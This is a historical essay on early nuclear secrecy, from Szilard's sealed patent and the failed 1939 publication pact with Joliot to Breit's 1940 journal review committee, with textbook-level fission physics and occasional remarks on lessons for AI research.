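# Szilard's self-censorship, the Smyth Report and the Progressive case: nuclear secrecy and what it shows for AI

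## The physics and the vocabulary of secrecy

Nuclear secrecy is the withholding of knowledge about nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, either by the scientists who discover it or by a government through the law. It began in the 1930s as a private worry of the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, and by 1946 it was part of US law. In 1939 and 1940, Szilard and a few allies tried to persuade physicists in several countries not to publish their results on uranium. In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the project that had built the bombs. In 1979, a US court barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

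All three episodes raise the question of who may learn a dangerous result and who decides. The historian of science Steven Shapin, in *Loose Talk* (2021), defines a secret as something that certain people know and that someone intends certain others not to know. By that definition, someone always has to decide who belongs in each group. The discoverers decided in 1939, the government in 1945, and a judge in 1979. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart 1976) describes the discoverers' dilemma as a choice between the tradition of open inquiry and keeping a deadly secret. The question can also come up very early. According to Wellerstein, in *Knowledge and the Bomb*, Szilard wondered whether to keep the chain reaction secret as soon as he thought of it in 1933, when nobody knew of an element in which it would work.

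People who build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of the same question, which explains some of the recent interest in the nuclear story. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) as a case study for people working on AI and other technologies that could reshape human affairs. He notes that the bomb was a weapon that rival states pursued in a world war, whereas the new technologies are not weapons in themselves, and companies and open academic groups may do much of the work on them. He compares the history to a traveller's account of a neighbouring country and warns against using it as a map.

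### Fission and the chain reaction

Understanding what there was to hide takes only a little physics, and nearly all of that physics was in the official history published in 1945. The history was written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth and soon became known as the Smyth Report.

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. Nuclei of medium weight hold together most tightly, as Smyth (1945) explained in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, so energy is released when a very heavy nucleus splits (fission) or when very light ones join. When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus and causes fission, the nucleus breaks into two unequal pieces and releases about 200 million electron volts, most of it in the motion of the pieces. Burning one atom of carbon releases about four electron volts.

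Splitting a single nucleus releases 200 million electron volts, which is a minute amount of energy. A useful or destructive amount requires more than 10^20 fissions, far more than any laboratory source of neutrons could produce. But fission also releases neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus and release more neutrons. This process is called a chain reaction. Smyth compared it to a fire, in which burning fuel ignites the fuel next to it.

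Whether a chain reaction can sustain itself depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the number of new neutrons that fission produces for each neutron present before. In Smyth's example, if 100 neutrons lead to 105 new ones, *k* is 1.05 and the reaction sustains itself. If they lead to only 99, *k* is 0.99 and it cannot. After a hundred generations, the original 100 neutrons become about 13,000 at 1.05 but fall to about 37 at 0.99. Smyth wrote that the whole uranium project depended on getting *k* above 1 in a practical system. In the autumn of 1941, almost three years after the discovery of fission, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi was still reporting a value of about 0.87 for his arrangement of uranium and graphite.

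A worked example shows what a large *k* does. The kind of uranium that matters for a bomb is uranium-235, so called because its nucleus has 235 protons and neutrons in all. One kilogram of it holds about 2.6 × 10^24 nuclei. Suppose that every fission causes exactly two more, so that *k* is 2. The generations then run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total number of fissions after *n* generations is

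1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1.

For *n* = 81 this comes to about 2.4 × 10^24, or nearly all the nuclei in the kilogram, so a single neutron doubling 81 times is enough. (At *k* = 1.05 the same kilogram would take roughly 1,100 generations.) The arithmetic is idealized because it assumes that neutrons keep finding unsplit nuclei until the end. But as in real explosions, practically all the energy comes in the last ten generations; after 71 of the 81, only about one nucleus in a thousand has split. A bomb therefore has to hold together until the reaction is nearly over. Smyth's chapter *Statement of the Problem* put the yield of a kilogram that held together this long at about 20,000 tons of TNT.

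The doubling depends on how many neutrons each fission sets free. Call that number ν (the Greek letter nu), and call *f* the share of those neutrons that go on to cause another fission. Then

*k* = ν × *f*.

If ν were 1, a chain reaction would be impossible, because some neutrons are always lost and *f* is therefore below 1. If ν is 2, half of the neutrons must cause another fission just to keep the reaction level. With the true value for uranium, which Weart gives as about 2.5, two in five are enough, and any higher fraction makes the reaction grow. By the beginning of 1939 it was already public that fission had been discovered and that it released a great deal of energy. The missing piece was ν, which groups in New York and Paris measured that spring. A good value for ν was the closest thing to an answer available in 1939 on whether a chain reaction was possible, and it was short enough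 to send by telegram. Even in June 1940, by Smyth's account, physicists at large knew only that the average lay between one and three, so they could not tell whether a chain reaction was impossible or well within reach.

### Uranium, plutonium and hydrogen

A chain reaction loses neutrons in several ways. Some escape through the surface of the material, though a larger lump loses a smaller share this way because its volume grows faster than its surface. Impurities absorb others. The loss that is hardest to avoid occurs in the uranium itself. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ only in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 but do not split uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons of intermediate speed. Fission releases fast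 neutrons that slow down gradually, so most of them pass through the speeds at which uranium-238 tends to absorb them.

One remedy is a moderator, a material mixed in with the uranium to slow neutrons down. The neutrons lose speed through repeated collisions with it, so more of them are slow when they next meet a uranium nucleus. A good moderator has light nuclei and absorbs almost no neutrons. Smyth narrowed the candidates to hydrogen, deuterium (a heavier isotope of hydrogen), beryllium and carbon. Carbon was attractive because American industry already made hundreds of tons of graphite a year, though not at the purity the work required. Uranium with a moderator makes a nuclear reactor, in which the chain reaction runs slowly and under control.

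The other remedy is to remove the uranium-238. In nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons can sustain a chain reaction without a moderator, which makes the reaction fast enough for a bomb. But the two isotopes are hard to separate because they are chemically identical and differ very little in mass. In 1940, hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes had been separated on a large scale. Many physicists who accepted the theory of a uranium-235 bomb therefore doubted that anyone would ever build one.

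Plutonium offered a way round the separation problem. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a reactor, it turns into plutonium through two radioactive decays. Plutonium undergoes fission much as uranium-235 does, but because it is a different element from uranium, ordinary chemistry can separate the two. This mattered for secrecy because a reactor, which looked like a device for generating power, could also make material for a bomb. A paper about reactors could therefore contain information useful for making weapons without its author knowing it.

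Everything so far concerns fission bombs, the type that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A hydrogen bomb draws much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of hydrogen's heavier isotopes. Fusion needs extreme conditions to start, and in a weapon a fission bomb provides them. The general idea was never much of a secret, but how the fission explosion sets off fusion was one of the most closely guarded secrets in the United States, and it was the matter at stake in the *Progressive* case. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* traces how that secret went from an icon of nuclear secrecy to appearing in children's textbooks.

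### Existence, route and detail

Several discoveries together showed how to build the atomic bomb, although people often speak of a single "secret". Weart drew up a partial list of those made between 1934 and 1940. Five were published in journals at the time and four were not. The published ones were mostly about how nuclei behave, such as that uranium splits, that neutrons come out, and that uranium-235 is the isotope responsible. The unpublished ones were about how to use that behavior, for instance by making plutonium in a reactor.

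Technical knowledge of this kind comes at three levels, which outsiders can learn separately. Existence is the knowledge that a thing can be done, such as that a fission bomb will work. Route is the knowledge of which approach works, such as that carbon will serve as a moderator. Detail is the knowledge of exact specifications, such as the measured figure for how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The levels overlap. The carbon figure is a detail, but it also settles whether carbon will work as a moderator, so a physicist who withholds it is protecting the route as well. Conversely, a rival who learns only that the route works has a strong reason to measure the figure independently.

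All three levels consist of things that can be written down, so they leave out practical skill and industrial effort. Shapin draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. The second kind of knowledge resides in practised people and working organizations, and is hard to pass on in writing. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bombs, also employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Ord puts the cost of all its scientific work, theoretical and practical, at 8 per cent of the total. He notes that this figure understates what the scientists contributed, because no country could have hired many more of them. Even so, a foreign government that had every formula in 1945 would still have had to pay most of the cost of building a bomb.

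The usual term for the danger in knowledge itself is information hazard, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as a weapon blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without specifications. Data hazards correspond to the level of detail, and idea hazards to existence and route. He suggests that the bare idea of a fission bomb may be all the guidance that a suitably prepared developer needs. The qualification "suitably prepared" is important, because in the 1940s preparation meant a supply of first-rate physicists and the industry of a great power. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which someone adds to a risk just by drawing attention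 to a potent idea that is already public. This complicates the common defence that a writer has only repeated what anyone could find in a library.

A feasibility leak is any event that shows outsiders that something can be done, even if it doesn't show how. The clearest example is the destruction of Hiroshima, which revealed what Shapin calls the biggest secret of the project, that such a weapon was possible, without revealing any of the design. Ord counts feasibility among the most important secrets, although it is a single bit of information, a yes or a no. It was valuable because it removed doubt. No government knew beforehand whether a bomb would take years or decades, or whether the money would produce a weapon at all, and that made a large commitment hard to justify.

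A feasibility leak is also the hardest kind to prevent, because both success and concealment can cause one. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

The main events, from Szilard's idea to the court case, fall in this order:

- September 1933: Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street, as the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts.
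- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover the fission of uranium in Germany.
- March 1939: Groups in New York and Paris find that fission releases neutrons.
- October 1939: President Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium holds its first meeting.
- Spring 1940: American scientists set up a committee to review sensitive papers before journals print them.
- 2 December 1942: Fermi's group in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
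- 6 and 9 August 1945: The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 12 August 1945: The US government releases the Smyth Report.
- 1946: Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act, which creates the legal category of Restricted Data, nuclear information that later commentators called "born secret".
- August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- November 1952: The United States carries out the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb design.
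- March 1979: A federal court bars *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb.

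## The attempt to keep fission results secret in early 1939

### A secret patent and a circle of trusted laboratories

In the spring of 1934, Szilard applied for a British patent on a process in which a nucleus absorbs one neutron and gives off more than one. He had no working example. His first candidate was beryllium, which turned out to be stable. Szilard (1968) explained in *Reminiscences* that a wrong published figure for the mass of helium had misled him. But the application contained the general theory of a chain reaction, including the idea that the material must reach a critical size.

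A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and ask for secrecy. Coombes (1935), the War Office's Director of Artillery, wrote that even after Szilard had explained his ideas at the Woolwich research department, the War Office saw no reason to keep them secret. But the Admiralty accepted the patent and sealed it in 1936, and it stayed secret until September 1949. Even that July, the Ministry of Supply (1949) told Szilard that the application seemed to rest on isotopes for which nobody yet had evidence.

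Szilard's motive for the patent is uncertain. By his own account, he had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs, did not want the idea to become public, and saw assigning the patent to the government as the only way to prevent that. When the researcher Katja Grace asked the historian about this in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), he said he thought Szilard mainly wanted attention. Technical and security officials had to see a secret military patent, and they might pay for experiments. The visit to Woolwich fits either motive. No money came, and a rival who had read the patent would still have lacked the reaction needed to make the idea work.

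In 1935 Szilard told one professor that physicists in the field needed something like a conspiracy. He made Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, a specific proposal, which Weart found in his papers. Physicists would share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. In a 1945 letter to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, Lindemann instead recalled Szilard advocating an agreement among scientists not to lend themselves to lethal uses of chain reactions. The letter is printed on the web page *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*. The agreement Lindemann recalled concerned what scientists worked on, whereas the 1935 proposal concerned what they published.

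The leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patents for money, and secrecy in science was foreign to them. Szilard had expected this response, and wrote that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

### Fermi, Szilard and the meaning of "conservative"

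Szilard had given up on a chain reaction by the end of 1938, and on 21 December he asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission, and on 26 January 1939 he cabled to cancel the request. He was then in New York without a post. The leading nuclear physicist there was Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that any work on neutrons from fission should stay secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

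Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. According to *America 1938 through November 1940* (Szilard 1960), a draft memoir filed with transcripts of Szilard's taped recollections, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

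Fermi had good reasons to oppose secrecy. He estimated a nine in ten chance that the alarm would prove false, while secrecy was certain to do some harm. He believed publication was basic to scientific morality, and open criticism is also how physicists catch their mistakes. Later that spring at Columbia, Fermi and Szilard concluded that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, and believed it until the physicist George Placzek visited and showed them the error. Fermi also acted on the danger by going to Washington in mid-March to explain the research to a group of naval and army officers.

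Szilard's case rests on the fact that a physicist can publish next month what he held back this month, but cannot recall a printed paper. Let *p* be the chance that a chain reaction works, *L* the loss if Germany gets the result early, and *c* the loss from delaying publication. If silence would certainly keep the result from Germany, it is justified when *pL* is greater than *c*. At Fermi's ten per cent, *L* only has to exceed ten times *c*, and delaying a handful of papers by a few months would do little harm compared with a German bomb. Placzek's correction also matters less than it seems to, because Szilard wanted friendly physicists to keep seeing each other's results.

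The argument's weak point is its assumption that silence works. If silence keeps the result from Germany only with probability *s*, the test becomes *psL* > *c*, which can fail when *s* is low even if *p* and *L* are large. Fermi's objections shifted toward this point during the spring. In January he doubted the physics, and by late March he was arguing that there was nothing left to hide.

John Dunning, whose group at Columbia had just confirmed fission, shared Szilard's worry. He wrote in his laboratory notebook on 27 January that the group had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of the international implications. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), who quote the entry in *Nuclear Fission*, think there was no chance of keeping it secret. Bohr and Fermi had announced fission at a conference in Washington the day before, and by 28 January it was front-page news there.

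### The February letter and the March measurements

The other person likely to look for fission neutrons was Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who had discovered artificial radioactivity with his wife, Irène Curie. He and Szilard were already in touch. Joliot (1937) had offered Szilard the use of his laboratory for an experiment once a new accelerator tube was ready.

In late January 1939, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram to Placzek from Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot. As Szilard remembered it, Halban wrote that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard concluded that Joliot was looking for fission neutrons. He was right, although Weart doubts that the telegram was about that work. If it did concern unpublished work, the secrecy was probably the ordinary kind, in which scientists hold back a result until it is ready so that nobody beats them to the next one.

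On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction would be possible, which might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York had discussed keeping such work out of the journals and asking colleagues in England and France to do the same, but they had decided nothing. Szilard would send a cable if they did. He added that if Joliot came to favour secrecy, his view would carry weight.

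So the letter contained no request, and the French could take the absence of a cable to mean that there was no plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy. The French now knew that they had a strong competitor who showed no sign of withholding results. Eight weeks passed without a cable. Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski recalled that they assumed the idea had been abandoned and "simply published".

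Meanwhile Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium, and sent to England for a block of beryllium. The hard part of the experiment was telling the few neutrons that fission releases from the many fired in to cause it. Radium inside beryllium gives off slow neutrons, so any fast ones had to come from the uranium. Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the test at Columbia on 3 March and saw fast neutrons the same afternoon. Fermi's group borrowed the source and found them by a different method. Together the two groups estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

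German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the Columbia physicists were finishing their papers. The physicists mailed the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi in Washington and argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea, but said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay printing.

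Almost at once they learned that the French had published a note in *Nature* reporting that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that secrecy no longer made sense. Szilard answered that the note did not give the number of neutrons per fission, which was the figure that mattered. He also thought the Americans could force Joliot to agree to secrecy by withholding their own results while still reading his. But this would work only if Joliot needed the American results, and the French had just published first.

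The two men left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

### The design of the scheme

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to have an agreement ready for him. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, was a close friend of Halban's, so on 31 March he signed a telegram to Halban that he and Szilard had drafted together. He said that the American authors had agreed to delay their papers, asked whether Joliot would do the same, and proposed a procedure:

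1. Authors send their papers to the journals as usual, which fixes the date of each discovery.
2. The journals put off printing until it is certain that no harm will follow.
3. Authors send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark.

The circle of laboratories came from the 1935 proposal, but the use of journals to certify priority was new. This was a clever addition because it let physicists keep a result secret without giving up the claim to have been first. The telegram did not specify who would decide that the danger had passed, or what would happen if someone broke the agreement.

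Support came quickly. Weisskopf cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett, describing the risk of grave misuse in Europe as remote but not negligible. Blackett and John Cockcroft backed the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner asked Paul Dirac at Cambridge to help, and warned him that the Americans were willing but would lose out if they alone kept silent. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined as well. He saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put anyone working on fission neutrons in touch with the group.

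Bohr, who was visiting the United States, did not think fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought it would be hard or impossible to keep truly important results from military experts. In mid-April he was still telling colleagues at Princeton that a bomb "would take the entire efforts of a country". But he agreed to cooperate, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing, though he apparently did not post it at once.

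At the Carnegie Institution in Washington, Richard Roberts and his colleagues had also seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments give off in the seconds after the nucleus splits and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The group promised to withhold future papers. By early April the plan had backing in the United States, Britain and Denmark, and Szilard needed only Joliot's agreement and Pegram's decision.

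### Why the French refused

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied from Paris around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because they had learned that a news agency, Science Service, had told the American press on 24 February about Roberts's work. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's neutrons were the delayed kind and harmless, and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would hold back their papers or thought everything should be published. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and favored publishing now.

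Weart pieced together several reasons that the French physicists recalled years later. One was that Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.

The French were also in a race, and if they kept silent while someone else published, the others would get the credit. The scheme would have let them prove later that they had been first, but a dated manuscript held by an editor would not have built their reputation in the meantime. Joliot's team thought power from reactors was much closer than bombs, and feared that they would struggle to finance the work unless they published first.

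They also doubted that everyone would comply with an unprecedented pact, and as far as they could see, only two Central European refugees on the fringe of the Columbia physics department were behind it. Szilard was a guest there. On 6 April, while the cables were crossing, Pegram wrote to confirm that Szilard could use the laboratory until 1 June. Weart thinks that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it, but Fermi's letter had not mentioned secrecy.

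A Science Service release of 16 March damaged the attempt at secrecy by mistakenly describing the French result as a confirmation of what Roberts's group had announced in February. The two groups had seen different neutrons. Weart infers that the French very probably read the release, from which they would have concluded that the secret was out in America and that Americans were getting the credit.

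Like Bohr and Fermi, the French also thought that manuscripts passing among laboratories in four countries were unlikely to stay out of German and Soviet hands, even if every laboratory joined and kept its word. They believed that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Hardly anyone had yet thought seriously about separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and nobody had discovered plutonium.

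The best evidence from the time of Joliot's reasons is his letter to Szilard of 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons and had found the question awkward. But physicists whom Szilard had not reached were also working on fission, and articles in journals and newspapers, in France and abroad, were already explaining what it could mean for energy. Joliot wrote that these were his only reasons. He accepted the principle of an agreement, provided that it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject. He mentioned neither credit nor funding. Perhaps they mattered less to him than his colleagues later remembered, or perhaps he preferred not to raise them with someone who was asking for a sacrifice.

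His demand that everyone be included makes strategic sense. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for Joliot from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), assuming he did fear a German bomb. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | All other laboratories stay silent | At least one other laboratory publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Joliot stays silent | 4: Germany gets no help; the French have a dated manuscript | 1: Germany learns anyway; someone else gets the credit |
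| Joliot publishes | 3: Germany learns from Paris; the French get the credit and the funding | 2: Germany learns anyway; the French share the credit |

If *q* is the chance that all the others stay silent, silence is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* to Joliot, and publishing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Silence is better only when *q* is above one half. If seven other laboratories take part and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that all seven do is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent, so Joliot should publish. If he thinks a bomb so unlikely that the credit matters more to him, the 4 and the 3 change places, and publishing is better whatever the others do.

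Columbia faced a similar choice and made the same decision. Pegram did not know how much support Szilard's friends had collected, and after some days he decided that secrecy was hopeless. According to Szilard, a misunderstanding also contributed. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, at the University of Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and took this as proof that they had leaked. But Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, under a pledge of secrecy, as part of the private sharing that was meant to make the scheme bearable. Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to print the papers.

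### What the April paper set off

On 7 April the French team sent *Nature* the figure that Szilard had most wanted to keep secret, the number of neutrons released per fission, and the journal printed it on 22 April. Their estimate of between three and four was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier to sustain than it is. At the team's figure of 3.5, fewer than three neutrons in ten would have to cause another fission to keep the reaction going, whereas the true proportion is two in five.

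Germany reacted within days. At Göttingen, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education after a colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, gave a talk on a "uranium burner". Participants at a ministry conference on 29 April decided to secure all the uranium in the country, and Germany then banned the export of uranium compounds. Separately, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. By the summer the army had an office for nuclear research, and Badash and colleagues note that no other power had such a military office when the war began.

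In Britain the paper impressed George Thomson of Imperial College, who warned the government and began experiments with uranium. On 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgian uranium. But Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe a bomb was feasible, and research nearly stopped before new calculations revived it in 1940.

The Soviet case is less certain. Weart writes that news of the French work "may also have played a role" there, "perhaps" prompting letters on uranium that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Badash and colleagues are more definite that Soviet physicists reacted to the French results. They repeat a report that Igor Tamm told his students that a bomb could now destroy a city out to ten kilometres. A remark to students shows that he saw the point, but it doesn't show that the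 paper started a programme. (What Soviet physicists later inferred from Western work is a separate story.)

Historians disagree about how much Joliot's refusal mattered. Weart says that the effort came "within an inch of success" and failed disastrously. Badash and colleagues are more fatalistic, arguing that several groups tend to make a discovery once its time has come. The timing of the German letters supports Weart on one point, because this paper prompted people to write to their governments. But a pact would probably have delayed matters only by months. The *Nature* note of March had already shown nuclear physicists what to measure, and Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, was outside the agreement. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at a Berlin institute, published a review of fission research in an open German journal, including a calculation that pointed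 to an exceedingly violent explosion.

Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes the study, the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His other efforts largely ended with Joliot's refusal, but they kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project in expectation. Even that may have mattered little, because the German programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Any delay must have come mostly from the papers that American physicists held back in 1940, since the immediate result of the 1939 campaign was that everyone published.

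In an interview with Grace, Wellerstein called the success of the 1939 campaign modest but thought it mattered later, because physicists who had spent a spring arguing over whether to publish were readier to accept a system of review. Some were already hesitating on their own account. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, at Birmingham, had doubts about publishing a paper on critical mass, but went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. Szilard had not given up. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might still be possible to stop certain publications later, as "a sort of second line of defense".

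## Censorship by physicists and journals in 1940

Szilard's second effort to keep fission research secret took almost a year to put in place. Weart describes how scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, and on anything else of remote military interest, when war broke out in September 1939. In the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, papers went on appearing much as before. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II* puts the worldwide total at almost a hundred articles on fission by that October. Szilard was therefore now most worried about American publications, which American physicists could stop without persuading anyone in Paris.

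Szilard hoped at first that the government would organize the censorship. He took a new proposal to Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, who chaired Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium. Szilard wrote that physicists who had not yet made a name should not have to give up publication without some compensation, perhaps an addition to their university salary paid from a special fund. Weart supposes that he was answering objections from the younger men at Columbia. The proposal addressed a weakness of the 1939 scheme, which relied on proof of priority. That may satisfy a professor, but a young researcher needs papers that an employer can read.

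The committee rarely met and left censorship to the physicists. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, the only answer Szilard could get came from an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen, who suggested that the scientists working on uranium together impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

### The papers that authors held back

Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on a reactor made of uranium and carbon, which he calculated had a strong chance of working. He asked Tate, the editor, not to print it until he gave permission.

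Caution was only part of Szilard's motive. He had heard nothing from Washington for months, and since the previous June nobody in the United States had run an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. In the reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled proposing to Albert Einstein that they reopen the matter with the government, and that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and was also willing to act. In March Einstein wrote to Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president, that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. Szilard was therefore also using the first American paper withheld in 1940 to press the government to act, by threatening to publish it. Einstein's letter helped to bring about the April meeting, and on 23 May Szilard told Tate that Briggs had asked him, on the committee's behalf, to delay publication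 further.

The next paper was the doctoral thesis of Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who had worked on fission with Fermi from the beginning. It dealt with the absorption of neutrons in uranium and was already in proof when Szilard persuaded him, in late April, to hold it back.

Then came the carbon measurement. The government had finally paid over the $6,000 it had promised, the physicists bought graphite with some of it, and Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A great deal depended on the figure. Suppose that an arrangement would reach *k* = 1.15 if the moderator absorbed nothing. If carbon takes 10 per cent of the neutrons, then

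*k* = 1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035,

and the reaction sustains itself. If carbon takes 20 per cent, *k* is 0.92 and the reaction dies out. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an error of a factor of two in one measurement could turn a workable reactor into an impossible one. Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very little.

Szilard went to Fermi's office and suggested that perhaps they should not make the value public. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram had decided for publication the year before, but he now had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the value secret. Fermi did. The result still reached the people who needed it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Sachs was reporting it to the White House by 15 May as a reason for more money.

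At the end of May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a short paper, "Atomic Energy from U238", and asked whether he should publish it. Turner thought it too speculative to do any harm, but wanted someone else to decide. He had worked out that a reactor would make the element later called plutonium, and that this element should undergo fission. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this, and Turner himself didn't realize that he had described what Weart calls the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret. This implied that there was an official policy, but Briggs had asked for a delay only in Szilard's own papers. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

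These decisions all depended on Szilard hearing about a result and talking to its author or, in Fermi's case, on a head of department stepping in. This could not last. In his May letter to Tate, Szilard predicted that more such papers would soon arrive and raise questions of principle. He asked Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, to try to set up a committee to regulate publication on fission.

### Breit's committee

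Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was the first to propose a committee to control what American journals printed. He had known Szilard and Wigner for years, and long conversations with them had convinced him of the danger. He was also a new member of the National Academy of Sciences and had a seat in the Division of Physical Sciences of its National Research Council, where he made the proposal at a meeting.

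Accounts differ on when Breit made his proposal. The Smyth Report places it at the division's meeting in April 1940, while Weart writes that Breit found a way around the problem at about the beginning of June. The National Academy of Sciences history dates the proposal to the spring and the formal committee to June, which probably explains the difference. If so, Breit made the proposal in April and began writing to editors some weeks later.

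Weart's notes of a telephone interview, *Gregory Breit* (1975), record Breit's memories of the reception. Some of those present were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later admitted to Breit that he had been wrong. Breit said his own subcommittee worked on isotopes, to avoid mentioning uranium. He did not include Szilard because there was some prejudice against him. The people Breit consulted had no official clearance. He trusted them, although someone in a high position worried about the reliability of the physicist Hans Bethe.

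The procedure was simple enough to run by post:

1. An editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, the Princeton mathematician who chaired the parent committee.
2. Breit usually mailed it to the other members of his subcommittee for comment. They were Briggs, Pegram, Urey, Wigner and Jesse Beams, a physicist at Virginia.
3. Breit told the editor what they had decided. Harmless papers went to print.
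4. A sensitive paper went only to a limited number of people working on the subject.
5. The author's claim to priority stood. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, as a book or otherwise, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

The 1940 system took two ideas from the telegram that Weisskopf and Szilard had sent to Paris in March 1939. A journal could record a manuscript as received without publishing it, and the paper could circulate privately among trusted readers. The telegram had not said who would judge whether a paper was dangerous, so Breit gave that task to six named people.

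Some editors and scientists were uneasy, but they agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The German army was then pursuing the remnants of the French army. According to Weart, Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks, although no law required anyone to obey him. The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest, and 237 journals were cooperating with it within a year.

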